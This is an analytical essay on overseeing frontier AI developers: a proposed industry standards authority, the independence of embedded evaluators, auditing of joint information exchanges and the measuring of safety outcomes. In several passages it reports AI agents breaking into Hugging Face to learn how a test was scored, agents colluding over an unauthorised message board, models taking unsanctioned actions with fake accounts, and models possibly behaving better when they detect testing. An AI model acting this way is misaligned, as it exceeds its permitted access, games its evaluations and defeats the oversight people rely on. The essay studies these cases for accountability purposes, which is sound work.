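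Some of the people reportedly under consideration for senior posts have reputations to lose, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and the researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. According to 李, the companies had not yet contacted some of the people on the list, so the list shows at most what kind of person they had in mind.

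Even well-qualified candidates can have conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR might want certification as an auditor. The Authority could require such candidates to give up the other role or stay out of decisions that affect it. Independence also depends on who can dismiss the chief executive. An unknown leader with a fixed term is in a stronger position than a famous one whom three companies can remove by a simple vote.

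### Costs for small and open-weight developers

Testing costs about the same for small companies as for large ones. Suppose the Authority required tests that cost $20 million for each new model. A developer that takes in $20 billion a year would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them and hardly notice. A developer that takes in $100 million would spend 20%, which might drive it out of business.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Once others have copies, these developers can't follow a rule that requires them to monitor for misuse or be able to withdraw a dangerous model. A standards body might consider that a good reason to restrict the release of very dangerous models. But applying the rule to every model would ban open-weight releases entirely, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

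The best way to address the worry about costs is to apply the rules only to the few models that could do great harm. The Authority would reportedly set the thresholds itself, and most open-source developers would fall below them at first. Fees could scale with a developer's size, as FINRA's do with its members, and shared testing tools would save small developers from building their own.

But a company that is left out also has no say in the rules. A developer below the threshold today might cross it in two years and find that its rivals have already written all of them. It would be fairer to give such developers committee seats from the start, before they owe any fees. Favouritism would also be easier to spot if the threshold depended on what a model can do, not on which company made it or whether its weights are open.

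Exempting open-weight models reduces safety, since an attacker who can't use a closed model may download an open one instead. The Authority can either cover these developers, which burdens them, or leave a gap that attackers can use. If it leaves the gap, it shouldn't claim to have made "frontier AI" safer, because its rules cover only its members' models.

### What a private body may lawfully decide

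The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let private companies make rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal help set working hours for the rest, who might be their competitors. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal producers propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, change or reject. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

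FINRA relies on the same principle, and courts still argue over its details. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Because the law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, expulsion can put a firm out of business, and the court was concerned that a private body could do this on its own authority.

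These limits would hardly affect the Authority as the companies have planned it. Its members would join freely and could leave, so it wouldn't exercise government power and could set almost any conditions that competition law permits. A constitutional problem would arise if Congress required every frontier developer to join, or if a law made the Authority's standards binding. Congress would then need to give a federal agency the final say over the Authority's rules and its most serious penalties.

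The founders avoid the problem only by leaving the rules without legal force. This may be reasonable for a year or two, while the body learns what works. Its charter could still, from the start, separate the people who write the rules from those who decide whether a member broke them, and provide for public comments and appeals. A federal agency could then take over supervision later without starting again.

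### What would happen to a member that breaks a rule

The most serious gap in the plan is that nobody has said what the Authority could do to a member that ignores it. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule and the chance of getting caught is *q*, the penalty must be larger than *G*/*q* to remove the temptation.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a month early, with a 50% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. Through 2021, FINRA's largest fine was the $57 million it imposed on the trading app Robinhood that year. A fine of that size wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to get caught. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would lower the necessary penalty to about $333 million, but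 fines alone still seem unlikely to be enough.

FINRA's real power is that it can stop a firm from doing business. A voluntary body could come closer to this in several ways:

- **A deposit.** Each member could place a large sum with a neutral party and lose it after a serious breach. The sum limits the penalty, so it would have to be large, which again favours rich companies unless it rises with revenue.
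- **Customers' contracts.** Hospitals, banks and government departments could buy only from members in good standing. This works if enough of them do it, and if a comparable model is available from someone else.
- **Insurance.** An insurer could raise the premium of a developer that fails an inspection or withdraw its cover, as the utilities' insurer could.
- **Named findings.** The Authority could publish each serious breach with the company's name. This costs almost nothing, and outsiders could use the findings to decide whom to trust.

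The companies' best argument for starting without penalties is speed. Congress had passed no federal law of this kind, and a body with modest powers can begin writing tests and training auditors now. Responsible Care did add outside certification, but only after well over a decade, and AI models change far more in one year than a chemical plant does in ten. The argument would be much more convincing if the founding documents set a date by which the Authority must have penalties.

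A law could also put outside pressure on members to follow the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would require testing and auditing (Amodei, 2026). If Congress passed such a law, following the Authority's standards might become the usual way to comply. Until then, a member that dislikes a rule can probably leave.

### The plan beside INPO and early Responsible Care

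The companies describe the Authority as a version of FINRA, but it would lack the supervisor and compulsory membership that give FINRA most of its power. INPO and early Responsible Care are closer comparisons, because neither could put a member out of business.

| Feature | Early Responsible Care | INPO | Planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belonged | Members of the trade association, but not the whole industry | Every operator of a nuclear power plant | Undecided, with three founders |
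| Who checked | The members themselves | INPO staff and people from other plants | Certified outside auditors, and perhaps the Authority |
| Cost of doing badly | No explicit penalty | Embarrassment before peers, and higher insurance costs | Not set out |
| Government behind it | General environmental law, but no supervisor for the programme | A regulator with inspectors at every plant and the power to close it | No supervisor at launch |
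| How much members suffered from one another's failures | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, and a share of the bill | Damage to reputation |
| What outsiders could see | Mostly the industry's own reports | The regulator's findings, but not INPO's | Unknown |

Having outside auditors would put the Authority ahead of early Responsible Care from the start. It would also have only a few members, all well known, so a failure at one would be harder to hide than a failure at one of several thousand chemical plants. In most other respects, the plan looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO.

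AI companies share a fate to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. INPO's founders thought about Three Mile Island in much the same way. But a customer who loses faith in one AI model can move to a rival's within a day, while a household in the 1980s couldn't switch to another nuclear company after an accident. One AI developer's failure can therefore bring its rivals new customers as well as suspicion, which weakens their reason to police it.

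The founders could tie their interests together more closely by setting up a common fund to compensate the victims of a serious AI incident, with every member paying in when the responsible company can't cover the damage. Google would then have a direct financial reason to worry about OpenAI's testing and to want inspectors who found problems early. Joining would be expensive for a company that expected accidents, so outsiders could also learn something about each member's confidence in its own safeguards from its decision to join.

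INPO could keep its grades secret and still be effective because an insurer and a regulator could act on poor performance. The Authority would not have the support of either at first, so it has much less reason to keep its grades secret. If it wants outsiders to put pressure on a careless member, it will have to name that member.

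## Bringing in independent validators

An outside assessor can read a company's private records and tell the public what they imply without publishing them. This makes assessors especially useful for joint initiatives, which often have good reasons for secrecy. But the public can rely on an assessor only if it provides independent validation. This means that whoever makes a claim does not control the assessor checking it, and that the assessor has enough access to find the claim false and the right to say so. Many arrangements meet only some of these conditions.

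### What independence consists of

Outsiders can check six parts of an assessor's independence separately.

| Question | Why it matters | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | An assessor may soften its findings to keep a client. | The company also buys other services from the assessor. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | A company can shop around for a lenient one. | The company can reject individual staff for any reason. |
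| What may the assessor see? | It can't report what it never saw. | It sees only documents that the company wrote for it. |
| Who sets the questions? | A company can steer the work towards its strengths. | The assessor can't follow up an unexpected finding. |
| Who may edit or delay the report? | The public may get bad news late or never. | The company can veto publication. |
| Who can end the work? | An assessor that fears dismissal may hold back. | The company can withdraw access at any time. |

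The oldest worry about outside assessors is that the company they assess pays them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year. But even an assessor that takes no money from the company and can write freely may miss the worst problem if it sees only what the company prepared for it.

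### How much confidence an audit can justify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

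In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only AAL-1, and nobody could yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4. A company that lies skilfully might therefore pass any audit now possible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold, because a new model can make an audit outdated within days. Governments should also create a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress set up for accountants after Enron. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and access if companies took this advice. The advice may still be right, but other people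 should help set the standards.

Evaluators have also published their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers the minimum conditions under which they should work. The non-profit laboratory Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A common format makes agreements easier to compare, but evaluators are still bound by the restrictions they document.

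### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. Of the arrangements announced in 2026, this one probably comes closest to AAL-2. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include Accenture, a consultancy that is also an Anthropic business partner.

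METR is a good candidate for independent validator as far as payment goes. It took no money for an earlier eleven-week study at Anthropic, although it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check at all, because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

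The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could remove METR, which a bank can't lawfully do to its supervisors. Anthropic would have to explain the removal to the public because it announced the arrangement so prominently. That is a real deterrent, but only while people are still paying attention.

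### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
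- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

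Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Of the four, Goodfire may do the most to make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should count its work as help for OpenAI, not as a check on it.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in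 before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint may stay silent.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots may grow. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

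### Who controls what the public reads

The companies' rights over the reports vary even between projects by the same assessor.

| Work | What the company may do | What the assessor may do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Veto publication, or redact any part | Publish if Anthropic doesn't use its veto |
| METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, August to October | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend on them |
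| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, announced in October | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report | Publish its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | See the report in advance and request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

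*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents the lack of a veto as the main news of the October arrangement. That lack is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's risk report review.

OpenAI's agreements also limit what Apollo and Transluce can publish. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

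OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It had already called for time to fix problems first when it set out its principles for assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a company skipped its own tests. An agreement should therefore allow delays only for findings that would help an attacker, and set a maximum length.

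### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are publicly funded government institutes, so they don't need the companies' money. In late 2024 they published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. But they have largely relied on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, and they answer to governments that have their own interests. A company might hesitate to show CAISI an alarming result after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

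The UK institute has shown that it will publish bad news. On 4 August, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The report was embarrassing for the institute too, because it had deliberately given the model internet access. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

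Anthropic and the institute each published another analysis in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). The disagreement is useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have had only the developer's explanation.

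### A favourable verdict on weak evidence

An assessor can agree with a company's conclusion while criticising its evidence, as METR did in its review of 20 October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. One of its eight main claims was that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company that is trying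 to make its models more capable can't rely on their limited abilities for long.

Even modest access affected METR's assessment. It read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR relied entirely on that document, so it was very unlikely to find a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out.

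Anthropic made no redactions and didn't use its veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft. This is decent evidence of candour, but it would be stronger without the veto, because outsiders never see the reviews a company blocks and can't tell how often that happens.

In its next project, METR had far more access, but readers saw less of the evidence. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An assessor with deeper access sees more secrets, so heavier redaction doesn't by itself show that a company has become less candid.

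METR's conclusions were still informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public figure was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more.

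Assessors can also show how a company influenced their work. After Anthropic responded to an earlier review, METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version in May, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could judge whether METR had corrected mistakes or softened its criticism.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

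These findings were unwelcome to OpenAI because they showed its controls had failed on a large scale. They also show the value of access. Hugging Face could see an attack on its servers, but METR needed records of the agents' messages and reasoning to explain why the agents attacked. The findings soon reached legislators when METR's president discussed the incident at a hearing on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

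The investigation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's general candour, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in. OpenAI could not have kept it secret and had good reason to accept an outside account. A company shows more candour when it lets an assessor look for incidents that nobody else knows about.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is right, but an embedded team might not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI's own staff had more access than any assessor and did not prevent it.

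Outside scrutiny can also help before the assessor reports anything. In the summer, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts to show METR, it came across a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident in them (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

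### Whether anyone audits joint initiatives

Each of these agreements is between an assessor and a single company. It is unclear whether any outsider has examined the records of the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange. Security firms have checked thousands of the flaws found through Project Glasswing, but confirming a flaw is different from auditing how Anthropic chooses partners or how quickly it passes on warnings.

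The closest precedent for auditing a group is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, let each approve what it would disclose, and published one report on all four. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which they would operate without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

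Four rival companies accepted the same assessor, METR, and let it publish a worrying conclusion. METR studied the risks inside each company, but not whether the companies kept their promises to one another.

An auditor of the Forum's exchange could pick some warnings at random from its records and find out what each recipient did with them. It could then try the original jailbreak again to see whether the fix worked. It could also check whether a recipient's sales or product teams had seen the warning, which would break the Forum's rules on permitted uses.

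The auditor could search each member's own records for serious weaknesses that the member never shared. This is the more valuable check, because other members can't easily do it. It needn't take long, because if a member had withheld one in ten of its serious findings, a random sample of 30 serious findings would include at least one withheld finding about 96% of the time. Since sharing is voluntary, the auditor would be measuring how much members share, not catching rule-breakers. The check would also miss any weakness that a company had never written down.

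### Problems that come with auditing a group

One advantage of shared funding is that, if dismissing the auditor requires a majority vote, a company can't remove it over a finding about that company alone. But all six members would dislike a finding that their exchange does little, and a small auditor could depend heavily on their combined fees. An auditor that earned a tenth of its income from each member would get 60% from the group, even though no single client looked important. Auditors should therefore disclose their total income from the group. An outside party, such as a panel of customers and insurers, could choose the auditor and set its fee.

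Expertise is harder to obtain. METR's study at Anthropic addressed one broad question at one company and took the equivalent of one person working full-time for about 28 weeks. The same effort at all six members would take one person more than three years. An audit of the exchange could be much narrower. However, the obvious candidates to conduct it, METR, Apollo and Transluce, already rely on some of these companies for model access. Even an unpaid assessor might hesitate to offend a company that it needs for its other research.

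The Forum could draw on a wider pool of people, because much of this audit requires ordinary skills. A financial auditor can check whether a warning arrived, who opened it and when. Only a few tasks, such as judging how serious a jailbreak is or whether a fix works, need an AI specialist. The planned standards authority might eventually certify more validators, although some of the same companies would be founding it.

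Secrets that belong to several companies create a different problem. Suppose Company B finds a new version of a jailbreak that Company A reported. The record describes weaknesses in both models, and either company may want to keep it out of the report. If all six members had to approve every finding, and each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, only about 26% of findings would be published.

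Members should instead agree before the audit starts which totals the auditor will publish, whatever the results. Each member could then ask for the removal of its own technical details, but not of another member's results or the conclusions about the group. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share directly.

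The auditor shouldn't send the full report to every member, because that would reveal each company's secrets to its rivals. Each company's board could receive the complete findings about that company. A government agency could receive the complete findings about the whole group if it had a legal duty to keep the technical details confidential.

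## Publishing methods and measuring results

Even an auditor with full access needs a claim that could turn out to be false. A hypothetical group might say that its members have fixed 90% of the jailbreaks they shared. That could be true if they repaired every dangerous jailbreak within days, or if they blocked the exact wording of the trivial ones and left the worst tenth open.

### What makes a claim testable

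Readers can tell these two groups apart if the number comes with six other pieces of information.

| What to publish | Example for the 90% claim |
|---|---|
| Definition | A jailbreak counts as fixed if the original wording and 50 variations all fail. |
| Method | A tester whom the members don't employ tried each wording 20 times. |
| Baseline | In the year before the exchange began, members fixed 70% of the jailbreaks that outsiders reported to them. |
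| Period | The figure covers every jailbreak that members shared in 2026, as tested on 1 March 2027. |
| Failures | Members shared 120 jailbreaks and left 12 open, two of which help with weapons. |
| Corrections | Anyone can report an error to a named person, and the group lists every change to an earlier figure. |

The baseline needs the most care, because almost any year looks good compared with the worst one on record. It should also measure the same thing as the new figure. The baseline in the table does this imperfectly, since the jailbreaks that outsiders report may be easier to fix than the ones members share. A group loses little by admitting such a weakness before a critic finds it.

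Groups should announce the period before it starts. Otherwise they can stop counting after a good month.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Suppose six developers work together to stop criminals from using their models to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The $2 million they spend is an input. The 40 warnings they exchange and the 150 filters they install are outputs. The outcome they want is less harm from ransomware.

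The developers can succeed at the first two and fail at the third if their filters don't work or the criminals switch to an openly available model. The Frontier Model Forum's $10 million for research is an input, so it shows only that the members spent money.

Some groups count outputs because outcomes are hard to measure. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against online child sexual abuse, acknowledges that prevention is difficult to quantify, so it counts "mileposts", which are changes that members make to their products, policies or operations. Members reached 317 in 2025, more than double the number in 2024. The total measures activity, but not how much the changes helped.

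Low output counts can be more informative than high ones, because an exchange that sent no warnings all year can't have prevented anything, while one that sent 1,000 may or may not have.

### Counting attacks that never happened

Prevented attacks usually can't be counted. If ransomware attacks fall from 50 a year to 40, the developers may have prevented 10, or the police may have arrested a gang. If attacks rise to 60, the developers may still have prevented 20 others.

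Success at preventing rare disasters is even harder to measure. Suppose one kind of catastrophe happens once every five years on average. Even if an initiative does nothing, it has about an 82% chance of getting through its first year without one. If it halves the risk, the chance rises only to about 90%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that the initiative works.

Aviation regulators had the same problem. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that fatal airline accidents were too rare to show whether any single safety measure worked, and recommended other indicators. Joint AI initiatives could use at least three such indicators.

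One measure is the time from report to fix, but members can easily make it look better than it is by averaging only the completed fixes. If they receive ten warnings, fix six within 30 days and leave four open for more than 90, they could report the average for the six, say ten days, and leave out the other four. The share fixed within 30 days, 60%, takes all ten warnings into account.

Another measure is the share of members protected against a known attack. If five of six members have installed a defence, the figure is 83%, but the sixth may serve half of all users. An attacker may also look for the unprotected company. The group should therefore also publish the share of users protected and the time until the last member installed the defence.

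The third is a repeat test of a known weakness. Developers often release new versions of their models, and an old jailbreak may start working again. The test result should be reported with the number of attempts. A tester who tries a jailbreak 100 times without success can be fairly confident that it works less than 3% of the time, but that may not be good enough. A jailbreak that works 0.5% of the time would probably fail all 100 times, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

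All of these are closer to outcomes than a count of warnings is, but a group still has to explain why it expects faster fixes to reduce harm.

### How American aviation measured a fall in risk

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to pursue this goal. By 2007 the team estimated that it had cut the risk by 73%, according to an article in AeroSafety World (2007) by a government analyst who had taken part.

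The team began with a list of accidents from 1987 to 1996 in which someone died or the aircraft was a total loss, and later extended it. It scored each accident for severity, then estimated how much each of its safety projects, such as better pilot training or new cockpit warnings, would have reduced the risk of that accident. It also tracked how far airlines and others had put the projects into practice.

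Suppose a crash that killed everyone on board counts as 1. If a new warning system would have had a 60% chance of preventing it, and half the fleet now has the system, the project removes 0.3 of that crash's risk. Adding up these reductions for all the accidents and dividing by the total risk gives a percentage like the team's 73%.

The 73% is therefore the team's estimate of how much of the old risk its projects should have removed, not a count of crashes prevented. But the article presents it as the fall in the actual risk of fatal accidents.

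*Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The FAA credited this to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The 83% is therefore a broader measure than the 73%, which covers only the team's own projects but depends on the team's own estimates.

One way to judge how much of the 83% drop to credit to the team is to compare it with the long-term trend. Werfelman (2024) reports a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had fallen by about half in each of the past five decades. If American risk had followed that trend, it would have dropped from 100 to 50 over the ten years, but it dropped to 17. The extra 33 points are about 40% of the total drop.

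This is only a rough guide. Earlier cooperation helped produce the trend, and the team may have kept it going when it would otherwise have slowed. But new aircraft could account for some of the extra 33 points. The team probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, but nobody can say exactly how much. Comparing the types of accident it tackled early with those it tackled late would give a better answer.

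Luck may have helped too. The 841 deaths in those 30 months were nearly half as many as GAO counted for the whole decade from 1988 to 1997, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The team compared its results with a ten-year baseline rather than with only the deadliest years.

The team's choice of measure is more open to criticism. The commission had set a target for the rate of fatal accidents, but the team reported fatality risk, a sensible measure of danger to passengers that gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of the people on board. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents as 13.9 "full planeload equivalents", a unit in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. In 2000, GAO found that the government bodies involved had not agreed on how to measure progress towards the target.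 Of the five project teams that had begun to put their safety measures into practice, only one had a way to tell whether they worked.

Still, the team reported that, by its own estimate, it had missed its target. Members kept sensitive data confidential, but outsiders could also check the results independently, because members couldn't hide a crash and government investigators publish reports on fatal ones. No comparable public record exists for AI incidents. A joint AI initiative that counts its own successes therefore deserves less trust than the airlines did, unless someone outside it also counts them.

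### Lantern's yearly counts

The Tech Coalition launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could warn one another about child sexual abuse that crosses platforms. A company that closes an offender's account can share a signal, such as a username or web address, and other companies then investigate on their own platforms. Like the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, Lantern handles material that it can't publish. Lantern reports its totals every year, however, while the Forum's February 2026 update gave no figures. The table combines figures from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

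| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reported results | 10 | 26 |
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that companies acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses that companies removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content that companies acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Neither the more than threefold rise in the second row nor the fall in the fourth reliably shows how Lantern's effectiveness changed. Companies shared 87% less account information in 2025, which could explain much of the 69% fall in action against accounts. The count of web addresses may not measure the same thing in both years, because most of the 2024 total consisted of addresses that companies had stopped users from sharing, and the 2025 report doesn't list that category separately. The Tech Coalition itself warns that changes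 from year to year reflect how companies track their results.

The figures show that companies act on one another's warnings, since each total leaves out action by the company that sent the signal. The Tech Coalition calls the 2025 figures a minimum because reporting is voluntary. In a 2024 trial, one company sent another the usernames of suspected offenders, and the second took action against 73.5% of them. This share is more informative than the totals, which can rise just because companies send more signals.

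Lantern's report also gives outsiders some evidence about free riding. Of the 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, 23 met the programme's standard for regular contributions, which can be signals, feedback or results, but only 15 had shared signals during the year. The report names the other eight members, including Zoom and Cloudflare, that weren't yet contributing regularly, so outsiders can ask them why. Some may have had good reasons, such as joining late.

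The counts can't show how many children Lantern protected, because an offender may open a new account the same day. They also don't show how often the signals were wrong. Companies withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025 because the signals had expired or no longer met the rules for sharing. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each withdrawn signal, so nobody can work out later how many were mistakes.

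Even careful reports contain errors. Lantern's 2025 report gives the number of accounts as 31,504 in one place and 31,485 in another. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* swaps the totals for web addresses and pieces of content. These errors don't change the overall picture, but a reader who copied the wrong table would get the size of the problem wrong, so a visible list of corrections is useful.

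### How well AI companies kept earlier pledges

The most detailed audit of an AI pledge covers eight promises that companies made to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and sharing information about risks. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and nine more followed over the next year.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence published by each of the 16 companies itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

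The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83.3% and Apple the lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some companies earned a point for membership itself, but one point out of 30 is only 3.3 percentage points, so this explains little of the gap. A better explanation may be that companies with large safety teams are more likely both to join the Forum and to publish what they do.

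The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two out of three. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because even if all five companies that earned points had scored two out of three, the average would be only about 21%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence, and the weights may still have been hard to steal. Some signatories barely develop their own models, and describing defences in full could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

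The results for information sharing vary widely:

| Question about information sharing | Companies with a yes |
|---|---|
| Does the company belong to a forum for sharing information? | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Does its forum share information on risks? | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Does it share non-public information with the government? | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

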